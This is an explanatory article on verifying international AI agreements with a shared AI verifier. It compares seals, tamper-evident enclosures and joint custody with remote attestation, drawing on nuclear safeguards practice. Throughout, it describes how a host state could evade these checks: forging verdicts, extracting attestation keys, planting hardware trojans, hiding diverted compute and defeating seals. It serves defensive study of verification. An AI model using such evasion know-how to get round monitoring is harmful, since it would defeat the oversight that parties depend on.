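# Physical custody of shared AI verifiers: seals, enclosures and joint access compared with remote attestation

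## What is a shared AI verifier, and what does each side fear from it?

A shared AI verifier is an AI system, together with the computer it runs on, that examines one party's confidential data and reports to another party only whether the data's owner kept an agreed rule. Two rivals might want one because each will accept a limit only if it can check that the other respects it, and neither will reveal its secrets to allow that check. Nuclear arms control faced the same problem earlier. One response was the information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows an inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* dates the first meeting of an American working group on information barriers to January 1999.

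Two rivals that rely on the same machine must each be sure that nobody has altered it. One way is physical custody, which uses seals, enclosures, shared keys, escorts and hardware inspection. Another is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the firmware and software it runs and the other party checks the statement from a distance.

### An example agreement

Suppose that two states agree to run only approved AI models in their large data centers, and that they keep a common list of those models. One state, the host, has a data center full of AI chips on its territory. The other, the inspecting party, wants to know that the host keeps to the list. (Writers on AI agreements usually call the host the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier".)

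For every job the chips run, the data center stores a record of the model, the input and the output, and the host immediately gives the inspecting party a hash of the record. A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string, so the host has committed itself to a record without showing it. Each week the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, and the host loads the matching records into the verifier, a locked rack in a side room of the same facility. The AI system in the rack checks whether each record matches its hash and looks for signs that an unlisted model did the work. It then displays "compliant" or "not compliant", which is all the inspecting party learns from the check.

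A simple program could compare hashes, but the AI system is there to detect disguised jobs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that a host could encode the weights of a forbidden model (the numbers that make up the model) in output that looks harmless. Human experts could look for such tricks too, but they would remember what they read. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that the parties can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They also doubt that people would add much when the material runs to gigabytes or petabytes.

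*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the closest real design. Devices on the host's network cables capture evidence of each job, and trusted computers re-run a random sample of jobs from records the host committed to beforehand. Cankaya presents the design as a draft, meant for an agreement between rival states and for existing data centers, and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

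### Forged reports and leaked secrets

The inspecting party fears a forged report. The rack stands on the host's premises for years, among the host's staff, and the host would gain a great deal from a display that reads "compliant" whatever the records contain. Arms-control specialists call the inspecting party's assurance on this point "authentication." Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001), in guidance for two US government departments, defined it as the process by which the monitoring party gains appropriate assurance that the reported information reflects the true state of the monitored item. The laboratory noted elsewhere that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the word more narrowly, for checks on the data.

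The host fears that the verifier will leak its secrets. The records contain what customers typed, how the host's best models answer and perhaps how its army uses them, and the machine that reads all this exists for a rival's benefit. Certification assures the host that the machine reveals nothing beyond the agreed report.

Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk to American and Chinese arms-control experts, stressed that both terms apply to the whole system, not just the box. In the example, a host can get a false "compliant" by loading doctored records, without touching the rack. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, writes that the inspecting party also needs assurance that the data came from the specified equipment, within the agreed time, and that nobody changed them afterwards.

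Most of the difficulty comes from measures that reassure one side but worry the other. If the inspecting party builds the rack, forgery becomes less likely, but the host has a rival's computer in its building, possibly with a hidden radio or memory. If the host supplies the rack, it has less reason to fear hidden hardware, but the inspecting party has more reason to fear forgery. Buying the parts on the open market does not solve the problem, because whoever last had the equipment alone could have changed it.

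Communication raises the same problem. The inspecting party wants a live connection to the rack so that it can detect interference immediately. Harack and colleagues accept that credible verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information, but add that every such flow gives an attacker another path. An air gap, which cuts the rack off from all networks, protects the host's secrets but leaves the inspecting party unable to monitor the rack between visits. Even a power meter can alarm the host, because detailed readings of power draw can carry data out under some conditions, though Harack and colleagues consider aggregated readings free of that risk.

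After an inspection, the inspecting party would like to take the rack home and pull it apart, but the rack has just read the host's secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, proposed using several copies of the equipment to avoid this problem. The inspecting party takes some copies, which have not been used in the inspection, back to its own facilities for hardware checks. The parties keep the rest under joint seal as spares, and they test the selected copy together before using it on the secret item.

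The inspecting party may have secrets as well. If the host knows which signs of cheating the AI system looks for, it can learn to avoid them, so the inspecting party will want to hide part of the test. The host will want to read all the code that handles its data. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides review the code and that automatic tests examine whatever stays hidden, but the two sides would then dispute the design of those tests.

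In a reciprocal agreement, each state is the host at home and the inspecting party abroad. A state that demands the right to open its rival's rack at any hour must expect the rival to demand the same, which should restrain both in negotiations.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is attractive because one mechanism addresses both sides' fears and nobody needs to visit the machine. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of a chip that isolates code and data from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the parts, which would work together in the example as follows.

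1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a unique secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to certify the attestation keys with which it later signs, and the maker issues certificates that tie those keys to a genuine chip.
2. When the rack starts, code in the chip's read-only memory runs first. It starts the firmware, which starts the boot loader, then the operating system, then the AI system. At each stage the machine computes a hash of the next piece of code and folds it into a protected register. If the register holds the value M, the next piece of code is c and the hash function is H, the register's new value is H(M ‖ H(c)), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value, the measurement, depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they started.
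3. The inspecting party sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip puts the measurement, the nonce and details of its own firmware into a report and signs it. Because the nonce is new each time, the host cannot answer with an old report from a day when the rack was honest.
5. The inspecting party checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the maker's own root certificate, and compares the measurement with the value that the approved software ought to produce.

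The host can run the same check. It reviews the verifier's software, works out the expected measurement, and loads no records until the rack produces that value. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies this rule to safety audits in which both the AI developer and the auditor have confidential information. The system releases data only if every measurement matches, and each participant checks the measurements itself instead of trusting a central service.

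A rack that runs an AI system also needs specialised AI chips, which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 has a separate attestation chain, and software on the main processor can collect the chip's report and bundle it with its own. This may not be strong enough for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before regulators could depend on it.

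### What attestation leaves to trust

A valid report proves that someone with a certified key signed a particular measurement. Trusting it any further requires assumptions, first of all about the chip's maker. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who holds the chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without owning the chip. A company in one of the two states may well have made the chip, and its government could press it for a copy of the key or a false certificate. The rival cannot rule this out by inspecting the chip. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and none can prove that two chips are identical.

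The key must also stay secret after the chip leaves the factory, which depends partly on the machine's physical security. Engineers designed these protections mainly against hostile software, such as a cloud company's administrators might run, but in the example the adversary owns the building and so has physical access to the machine. Baker and colleagues record several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets got past leading companies' hardware protections, and Gloria Z thinks a state with physical access could extract keys relatively easily. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not intend the protections on the H100's generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attack.

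A measurement can also leave out settings, command-line options and environment variables that change what the software does, which would let a host alter the rack's behavior while the hash stays the same. The measurement describes the software at launch, so an intruder who takes over the operating system an hour later does not change the value in the register unless the designers built in further checks.

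Finally, the approved software may be bad. Attestation establishes only that the code in the rack is the code both sides approved. For ordinary programs, reviewers can read the source code and check that anyone who compiles it gets an identical result. But an AI system's behavior comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can review in that way. A hash can show that nobody has swapped the weights since approval, but it can't show whether cleverly written records could fool the verifier.

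Physical custody helps with only some of these assumptions. It can prevent the host from physically accessing the chip, which protects both the key and the running software. It can give the inspecting party reason to trust the machine without relying on the chip maker, provided that the parties also controlled how the machine was made. It cannot correct poor judgment by the AI system.

### The life of the machine

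The designer of a chip or circuit board can add a hidden function that stores secrets for later collection or changes the verdict on a secret cue. Such a malicious change is called a hardware trojan, and each side has reason to worry that the other's engineers will add one. Baker and colleagues propose a single common design for monitoring devices that is as simple as possible, open to both parties and perhaps developed jointly. But an AI verifier can only be so simple, because large models need advanced chips, which nobody can inspect. The parties could put such a chip inside an enclosure of older, simpler parts that they can check or make together, and let those parts control every wire in and out. The enclosure would limit what a compromised chip can leak. To guard against a wrong verdict, another computer would have to repeat the work.

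Both fears remain during manufacture. A factory can depart from a sound design, and its staff can copy the secret key as they write it into the chip. The parties can oversee production jointly and pick finished units at random to destroy and study. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer under an electron microscope. Such sampling works well against a change that affects many units, but Harack and colleagues caution that it gives little protection where one altered chip is enough. A scheme with one rack is such a case. A microscope also cannot show whether a factory worker kept a copy of a key, so the parties would have to watch the key being generated.

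Whoever transports the machine has a chance to swap or modify it. If the host carries it, the inspecting party fears a forged report later, and if the inspecting party carries it, the host fears a hidden transmitter. Seals on the crate and escorts from both sides address both fears. A seal is a device that nobody can open and reclose without leaving a sign, so it reveals entry but does not prevent it.

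Installation matters because a sound verifier on the wrong cable reads whatever the host chooses to send it. The inspecting party will want its own people there to check the wiring, and the host will not want a rival's technicians moving freely around its site. Nuclear inspectors have worked under continuous escort for decades, and the same practice fits here. The inspecting party also needs a mark that is hard to copy, so that it can recognise the rack on later visits. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, which forms a random pattern that inspectors can photograph.

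The inspecting party fears forgery most during use, which may last years, because the host is alone with the machine most of the time. Its physical defenses against this are seals, cameras and a tamper-evident enclosure, which is built to show signs of interference at a later check. A tamper-responding enclosure also reacts to a break-in, for instance by erasing the keys immediately. The host has to consider side channels, the unintended paths by which information leaves a machine, such as radio emissions, power draw and timing. It can put the rack in a shielded room, control every cable, and search people on their way out.

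Baker and colleagues divide the work this way in what they call trusted clusters, small groups of computers kept apart for checking declarations. The inspecting party provides the chips, secures them physically and operates them. The host supervises and controls everything that leaves the room. Neither has to rely on the other's assurances about the part it cares about most, and this seems to be the most promising principle for the rack in the example. It can't stop the host from sending soldiers to seize the room, however. Seals and cameras deter a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects to go undetected. For a host that no longer cares about detection, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machine on its own.

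Repairs give the host a legitimate reason to open the enclosure, and AI chips fail often. A host could also cause faults on purpose. To reduce the temptation, the parties can replace the whole faulty unit with a spare kept under joint seal, with both present, instead of repairing it in place. The faulty unit stays in the building because it holds the host's secrets. Firmware updates need similar care because a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign them. Baker and colleagues want a way to revoke that authority when a party does not trust the designer.

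At disposal, the positions reverse. The host now worries about what the machine's memory holds and will want to grind the storage to dust, while the inspecting party would like a last look inside for evidence of past tampering. Each gets most of what it wants if they examine the rack together on the host's premises and then destroy it together. They have to destroy the chip that holds the key as well. Otherwise a genuine key could go on signing reports for a machine that no longer exists, so the inspecting party should also remove that key from its list of accepted keys.

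### The verifier and the data center around it

All these measures protect one rack, but they don't establish whether the records that go into it are true and complete. Even a perfectly guarded verifier will display "compliant" if the host gives it records of only the compliant jobs.

Attestation of the data center's own chips does not close this gap by itself. Gloria Z describes a server that runs an approved model in one isolated virtual machine, with flawless attestation, while a second virtual machine on the same server runs something else. Neither machine can see the other. In her example, a data center has 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the host diverts 1 percent of the total. The diverted 10^17 operations a second would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about 116 days. She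 calls the estimate rough, but an inspecting party would need to account for nearly all of the computing power to rule out such a case.

That task needs different tools from those that guard the rack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between the data center and the outside world and hashing whatever passes. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and the host must send that data to a separate facility that checks it without exposing it. Baker and colleagues add power meters and other sensors, which would show whether the chips did more work than the host declared. Inspectors also have to look for data centers that the host never declared.

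Two states can plausibly escort, seal and watch a single rack from the factory to its destruction. Doing the same for 10,000 working chips, which constantly break down and need replacement, would be much harder, and most proposals settle for monitoring the site's cables, power and entrances. In the example, the rack also sits on the host's territory, which favors the host. For the sensitive checks, Harack and colleagues would prefer a separate data center in a neutral country, controlled jointly so that neither party can reach the machine without the other.

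## What can a seal show, and how often have seals been defeated?

Inspectors cannot stand beside the rack for years, so on each visit they need to find out whether anyone has opened it since the last one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, have the same problem with storage casks and rely heavily on seals.

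A seal has a closure, such as a loop of wire through a door handle, which nobody should be able to undo without damaging it. It also has an identity, usually a number and some feature that is hard to copy, so that the host can't replace the seal with an identical one. Inspectors record the identity when they apply the seal, and at the next visit they check the seal against the record. If the closure is whole and the identity matches, they conclude that nobody went through the door. An attacker can open the closure and repair it, copy the identity, alter the record, or rely on a tired inspector to compare carelessly.

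Attestation also compares a present value with a recorded one, but it gives no evidence about whether anyone opened the box.

Inspectors use seals to maintain "continuity of knowledge", meaning that whatever they established before closing the container still holds when they return. According to the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*, they verify a cylinder's contents before attaching the seal.

### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

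Since the 1960s, the IAEA has used one kind of seal that is a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. The inspector passes a wire around the item and closes the capsule over the wire by snapping a cap onto a base. The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* explains that both halves have unique markings on their inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing the seals. At the next visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record.

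An inspector would notice a crude break-in at the next visit, but a good forgery might go undetected until the seal was examined in Vienna. Visits can be far apart, and the IAEA describes an inspector closing a container and returning three years later. The rack in the example issues a verdict every week, so a forgery that went undetected for three years would leave about 156 verdicts in doubt.

Inspectors can check a fiber-optic COBRA seal on the spot, without sending it to Vienna. The seal uses a bundle of optical fibers instead of a wire. Closing it cuts some of the fibers, so light sent through the loop produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at sealing and compares it with a new photograph at each later visit. A breach can still go unnoticed until someone visits. The IAEA often puts a COBRA seal and a metal cap seal on the same item.

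Electronic seals contain a memory for events and a microprocessor that monitors the loop. The IAEA uses them to log the time, date and duration of every opening, and an inspector can compare that log with the openings the operator reported. If the seal transmits its data, the inspecting party can learn of a breach almost immediately. Otherwise it learns of the breach only when an inspector reads the memory. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which the agency had installed in eight facilities in four states. The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

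An electronic seal is a small computer with memory and a means of communication. Attached to a rack that holds a shared AI verifier, it could leak the host's secrets, a risk that matters much less with a cask of spent fuel. The host could reasonably refuse a wireless seal and allow readings only over a cable that it controls. If the inspecting party trusts the seal's log because the seal signs it, that party again depends on a secret key inside a device on the host's premises, which is one of the weaknesses of attestation.

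The newest passive seal, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, has no electronics to worry the host, runs without batteries and can be applied without tools. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) expected that checking seals in the field would make inspectors' work more timely. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspector photographs the seal with a special device and compares the pictures with reference photographs from the day of sealing. As with COBRA, a breach can go unnoticed until the next visit. The IAEA said in 2025 that it was gradually replacing the metal caps with this seal. Two rivals could each keep a copy of the reference photographs, so that neither could alter the record alone.

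Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports, citing an IAEA video shown at the Vienna symposium, that the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. The number of seals verified is down from 27,900 in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023, according to IAEA figures. These are counts of checks, so we can't tell from them how many seals someone opened and closed again without leaving a sign.

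Checking a passive seal also requires a visit, which the host can refuse. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes the agency's warning that the "loss of continuity of knowledge" needed urgent attention. Seals in Iran may still be intact, but inspectors cannot know until they return. Remote monitoring reduces the need for visits. The IAEA credits remote data collection, unattended instruments and cameras with helping it maintain knowledge of facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

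### Johnston's tests

Roger Johnston led a team that looked for weaknesses in security devices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. Los Alamos's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected, so just cutting a seal off doesn't count.

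By that standard, the seals did badly. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that in an early study the team had defeated every seal it examined, taking between three seconds and two hours, and four minutes on average. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, examines 94 seals with a focus on tampering with computers and storage media. The later *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assesses 198 seals more thoroughly. The team's later summaries cover 244 mechanical and electronic designs, with prices that differ by a factor of 10,000. The counts apparently overlap, since 94 and 198 add up to more than 244.

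The team defeated all 244 designs. The figures below describe the fastest attack on each, by one person using low-tech methods.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of seals took much more effort to defeat. Buyers could not identify that minority by price. An extra dollar of price went with about a quarter of a second of extra attack time, and both price and technical sophistication correlated only weakly with resistance. Over half of the designs tested were in use for critical applications, and 19 percent, or about 46 designs, had some role in nuclear safeguards.

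The testers' expertise is a weak reason to discount their numbers, because the adversary here is a state with its own laboratories rather than a thief in a hurry, and it can obtain samples of the seal and practice for months. A better reason for caution is that the team published the numbers before the IAEA introduced its new passive seal and its newest electronic one, so they are not direct evidence about either.

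According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people, so an inspector trained in how a particular design fails should be harder to fool. The laboratory's team reported simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60 percent of its attacks. Some were small changes to the seal, but more were changes in how people install and inspect it. Another 27 percent of the attacks had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. These percentages count attacks that have a remedy and don't measure the share of break-ins that a trained inspector would catch. Two parties to an agreement could measure that share by having their own experts defeat some seals, mixing those with untouched ones, and asking the inspectors to find them.

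They should do so before adopting a design, because makers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat (Johnston 2006, *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*). Johnston also argued that any seal can be defeated and that no single seal is best, since the right choice depends on the adversary, the container, staff training and many other factors.

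Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommended deliberate attempts to find vulnerabilities and more attention to insiders. They also wanted the profession to appreciate how much domestic and international safeguards differ. The distinction matters for data centers because a company's seals normally protect its equipment against thieves and disloyal employees, whereas under a treaty the suspect is the building's owner, who controls the guards and the corridor cameras.

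### Seals among other safeguards

The usual reply to results like Johnston's is that nobody should rely on a seal alone. A seal makes secret entry harder and riskier, and other measures may catch what it misses. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, apply this reasoning to AI agreements generally. They concede that no single method is foolproof but expect the strengths of some to cover the weaknesses of others. Nuclear inspectors similarly pair a COBRA seal with a metal cap or point a camera at a sealed cask.

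An imperfect seal can still deter tampering. Suppose the host gains G from undetected tampering, loses L if the inspecting party catches it, and expects to be caught with probability d. Tampering then has an expected value of (1 − d)G − dL, which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L). If the host would lose nine times what it could gain, a chance of detection above 10 percent is enough to deter it. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance must exceed 50 percent. Combining several checks raises d. A seal check and a camera review that each catch half of all break-ins would together catch 75 percent if they fail independently.

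That last condition is doubtful at the host's own site. The same insiders may be able to reach both the seal and the camera, and a staged power failure could stop the camera for the minute someone needs to tamper with the seal. The d in the formula is also the host's estimate. A state that has rehearsed on a hundred copies of the seal will have a more accurate estimate than the inspecting party's, possibly a much lower one.

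A second difference from nuclear practice is that tampering is harder to detect if the seal fails. When someone takes plutonium from a cask, inspectors can often discover the loss by measuring again. A host that opens a rack can add a tiny device and leave everything else in place, and inspectors can't find it simply by repeating a measurement. One successful entry might then corrupt every later verdict. So G may be large, and verification depends more on the seal than it does with a cask.

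The reply therefore seems right that seals can deter tampering, but it seems to overstate what they prove. If the host fears exposure, a well-tested seal under a camera the inspecting party controls is cheap and worth having. But an intact seal by itself should not persuade the inspecting party that a rival state left the rack alone. It would need other evidence, such as video covering the whole period or a later examination of the hardware.

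### The openings in a server rack

Inspectors can cover the obvious way into a cask by sealing its lid, but a server rack has doors at the front and back and side panels that technicians can remove. A seal on the door handle does not secure the rack if someone can take out the hinge pins or unscrew a panel, so inspectors have to seal or permanently fix every part that comes off. Nuclear inspectors use bolts that are themselves seals on underwater fuel containers, and identify each bolt by the pattern of its ultrasonic echoes. A similar bolt could hold a rack panel if someone adapted it to thin sheet metal.

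Other openings have to stay open for the machine to work, such as those in the side of the rack for network cables. A seal over each connector can show that nobody unplugged the cable and fitted a device in between, but it gives no evidence about the rest of the cable or what the host sends through it. An attacker who takes over the software through a permitted cable leaves every seal intact. The host can also disturb the power supply from outside, and a well-timed disturbance can make a chip skip a step in its program. A filter and a backup battery inside the sealed space would make this harder.

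Air cooling needs vents, and a vent may be wide enough for a probe or a thin tool. Inspectors can cover it with a fixed metal mesh, but they must then check the mesh for cuts and repairs at every visit. Liquid cooling needs smaller holes, though the pipes have couplings that technicians disconnect during maintenance.

Service ports need the most care because their purpose is to give access. A USB socket accepts storage devices, and most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware. The parties can plug these ports and seal the plugs, or remove the ports before the rack enters service. They also have to disable the controller's network connection, since an administrator could otherwise use the controller remotely.

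Sealing the room instead of the rack's panels might be simpler. It takes fewer seals, but the walls, floor and ceiling become part of the closure, and every entry breaks the seal. The IAEA's laser curtain, a related option, detects intrusions into a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. By the end of 2024 the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. An enclosure that senses intrusion over its whole surface would apply the same idea to a single rack.

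### Repairs

Replacing a failed part inside the rack means opening the rack, which breaks at least one seal. Even swapping the whole unit for a jointly sealed spare requires opening the rack. A new seal gives no evidence about what happened while the door was open, so the inspecting party has to rely on people or cameras that watched the work.

The two parties therefore have to decide who may handle seals. *Developing Reliable Safeguards Seals for Application Verification and Removal* (2017) describes the IAEA's practice of letting a facility's operator apply seals or remove them, but never both. An operator who could do both could open a container and reseal it at any time. The paper concerns a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where staff would seal and unseal casks roughly every day for decades. Even if the operator did one of the two tasks, inspectors would have to be present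 continuously at one or more sites.

The host's staff could remove the rack's seal and take out a failed unit at any hour. The machine would then stand idle until inspectors arrived to watch the replacement and apply a new seal. An electronic seal would log the time of each opening, which would help inspectors distinguish a declared opening on Tuesday morning from an undeclared one on Sunday night. The parties can also reduce the number of openings by placing parts that wear out, such as fans and power supplies, outside the sealed space.

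The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an attacker has to plan an attack and exploit the result, so good practice is to replace seals periodically. Each replacement gives the inspecting party a fresh record but requires a visit.

This work is manageable for one rack but becomes onerous for a whole data center. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the earlier example of diverted computing power are installed eight to a server, and each server needs one repair a year that breaks two seals. The site's 1,250 servers would then need 2,500 new seals a year, about a tenth of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025.

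### A machine that was already bad

If someone planted a hardware trojan in the rack before the inspecting party sealed it, every later inspection would find the seal intact. The inspectors would correctly conclude that nobody had opened the rack since, but the trojan would still be there. The seal could even make the problem worse, because it stops the inspecting party's own technicians from freely opening the machine to look, and each successful check may add to the inspectors' confidence in the machine.

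Nuclear inspectors avoid much of this problem by measuring the material before they close the container. Advanced chips can't be checked in a comparable way because, as Harack and colleagues noted, imaging one in full destroys it. Seals on the crate would leave fewer opportunities to swap the chip in transit, but each seal covers only the time from when it is applied until it is next checked. Later seals can't show what happened at the factory or, for example, in a customs shed if the crate sat there unsealed for a night.

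Seals and attestation can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the parties recorded the rack's attested measurement at installation and then sealed the rack, the seal would help protect the chip's key, and attestation could reveal a change someone made to the startup software through a cable. Neither would detect a trojan that the chip's maker built in.

Seals are better suited to supporting the more modest claim that chips have not been removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could visit data centers, count the AI chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. A seal could support the same count, because inspectors can count the chips in a rack by looking. If a trustworthy seal is intact a year later, the chips should still be there, whatever they have been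 computing.

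## What does a tamper-evident enclosure add around AI hardware?

Even if inspectors seal every removable part of the rack, someone on the host's staff could drill through the metal, push a thin probe onto a circuit board and read or change the signals there. An enclosure that detects intrusion anywhere on its surface would expose the drilling.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks of a break-in, which help only once someone looks for them, whereas a tamper-responding enclosure uses sensors and its own power supply to act during the break-in. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking what chips did in the past, because a party that expects inspectors to find damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Securing a promise about future use requires a tamper response that disables the chip, since a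 state that openly quits an agreement no longer minds leaving marks.

The shared verifier in the example reports only on the past, so tamper-evident marks may be enough for everything except the rack's signing key. The key needs a tamper response, because a host that copied it could forge reports until the next inspection, which may be years away.

### Sealed computers that guard keys

Engineers already build tamper-responding enclosures for hardware security modules, which are small sealed computers that hold cryptographic keys and sign or decrypt data on request without releasing the keys. In the best modules, a fine mesh of conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board, and a circuit constantly monitors the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts a track, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the keys. A battery keeps the monitoring going if someone unplugs the module.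 Other sensors respond to conditions that might prevent the erasure, such as an abnormal supply voltage or extreme cold, which can make memory chips hold their contents without power.

The US government standard FIPS 140-3 sorts cryptographic modules into four levels. Level 1 requires little more than production-quality parts, and level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. From level 3, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its critical secrets (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). At level 4, the protection must cover the module from every direction.

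The difference between the top two levels matters. Amazon's module for its key management service has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a switch that triggers erasure when someone removes the cover. An attacker might avoid the switch by cutting through another part of the case. IBM's 4767, a card that plugs into a server, is certified at level 4 and uses a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors.

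Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Staat and colleagues cite an analysis that found an older IBM model, the 4758, had good protection against physical attack. Researchers did extract a key from a 4758, but they did it by attacking its software.

This record is harder to interpret than Johnston's published attacks on seals because makers of secure modules tend to keep their designs secret, so outsiders have had little chance to test them. A state that found a weakness would also have no reason to announce it. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

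The parties could put such a module inside the rack to hold the signing key. This would make the key much harder for the host to copy, but the host could still interfere with the AI chips, and the module would sign whatever verdict they sent it. The enclosure therefore has to cover the AI hardware too, which is much larger and hotter than a plug-in card.

### Covers that produce their own key

A battery is a liability on a machine that runs unattended for years, because once it fails, nobody can tell whether someone tampered with the sensors while they were off. The machine therefore has to treat the loss of power as an attack.

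A physically unclonable function avoids this problem. It derives a secret key from tiny random differences that arise in manufacture, so the machine doesn't have to store the key. Vincent Immler and others have developed covers for small modules that work this way. In the version Petrie and Aarne discuss for AI chips, the enclosure wall contains a conducting mesh, and the machine computes the key from measurements of the mesh. A hole in the wall changes the measurements, so the machine computes the wrong key and can no longer sign reports or decrypt its data.

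This would suit a shared verifier well. A valid signature would be evidence that the enclosure was intact when the machine last derived its key, and the inspecting party could check the signature every week without a visit. The parties would get some of the convenience of remote attestation from a physical barrier they could inspect.

Petrie and Aarne estimate, however, that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so the cover would also need active sensors that react within milliseconds. Once derived, the key passes through ordinary circuits that an attacker could probe, though the designers can make those circuits unreachable except by breaking the cover. The parties would also have to watch together when the machine first derives the key, as they would when a factory writes a key into a chip. Petrie and Aarne offer the idea as a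 design option for AI hardware and report no test of it on an AI chip.

### Radio waves inside a server

Security meshes are brittle and difficult to manufacture, and they can't be resealed once opened. Staat and colleagues wanted a method that could protect a whole server and still allow maintenance, so they put two antennas inside a metal case. One antenna sends a radio signal, which bounces off the walls, boards and cables before it reaches the other. The received signal depends on where everything in the case is, so inserting an object changes it.

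The system records a reference response, H₀, then repeatedly measures the current response, H, and raises an alarm when the distance between H₀ and H exceeds a threshold. Fans and temperature changes also alter H. The threshold must be high enough that these changes don't make the machine erase its keys, but low enough to detect a thin probe.

To test this, the researchers drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot push medical needles through them. The needles stood in for an attacker's probe, and the researchers assumed that a system able to detect a needle would also detect an open lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. In a running Dell server, with its fans on and its computing load varying, the system reliably detected 1 mm needles inserted 40 mm deep over 10 days.

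The second result is the relevant one for a verifier, but it is more modest. The server was 9 cm tall, so 40 mm is almost half its height, and a thinner or shallower probe might go undetected. Complex interiors can also have areas that the radio waves barely reach. The test lasted only ten days, whereas inspectors may leave a machine alone for years.

The first design also assumed that an attacker could not predict how the signal would change, but a state could find out by building an exact copy of the rack. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows the reference response and can inject a false radio signal to hide the intrusion. Its remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector has two settings, so the panel has 2^64 possible configurations,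 and the attacker does not know which one is in use.

The researchers inserted needles 0.3 mm thick to a depth of 20 mm at 250 positions in a working desktop computer. With a signal spanning 7 GHz, the system detected the needle at every position. Regulators may not allow such a wide signal, so the researchers also tried a band of only 20 MHz. At one of the better frequencies, the system missed 77.2 percent of the insertions with the panel in one fixed configuration, and between 36 and 70 percent with random configurations. The researchers report that a narrow band becomes workable if the panel is tuned to minimize the received signal, which requires no knowledge of the attack. The parties would need to check that a panel tuned for sensitivity still has enough possible configurations to be hard for an attacker to predict.

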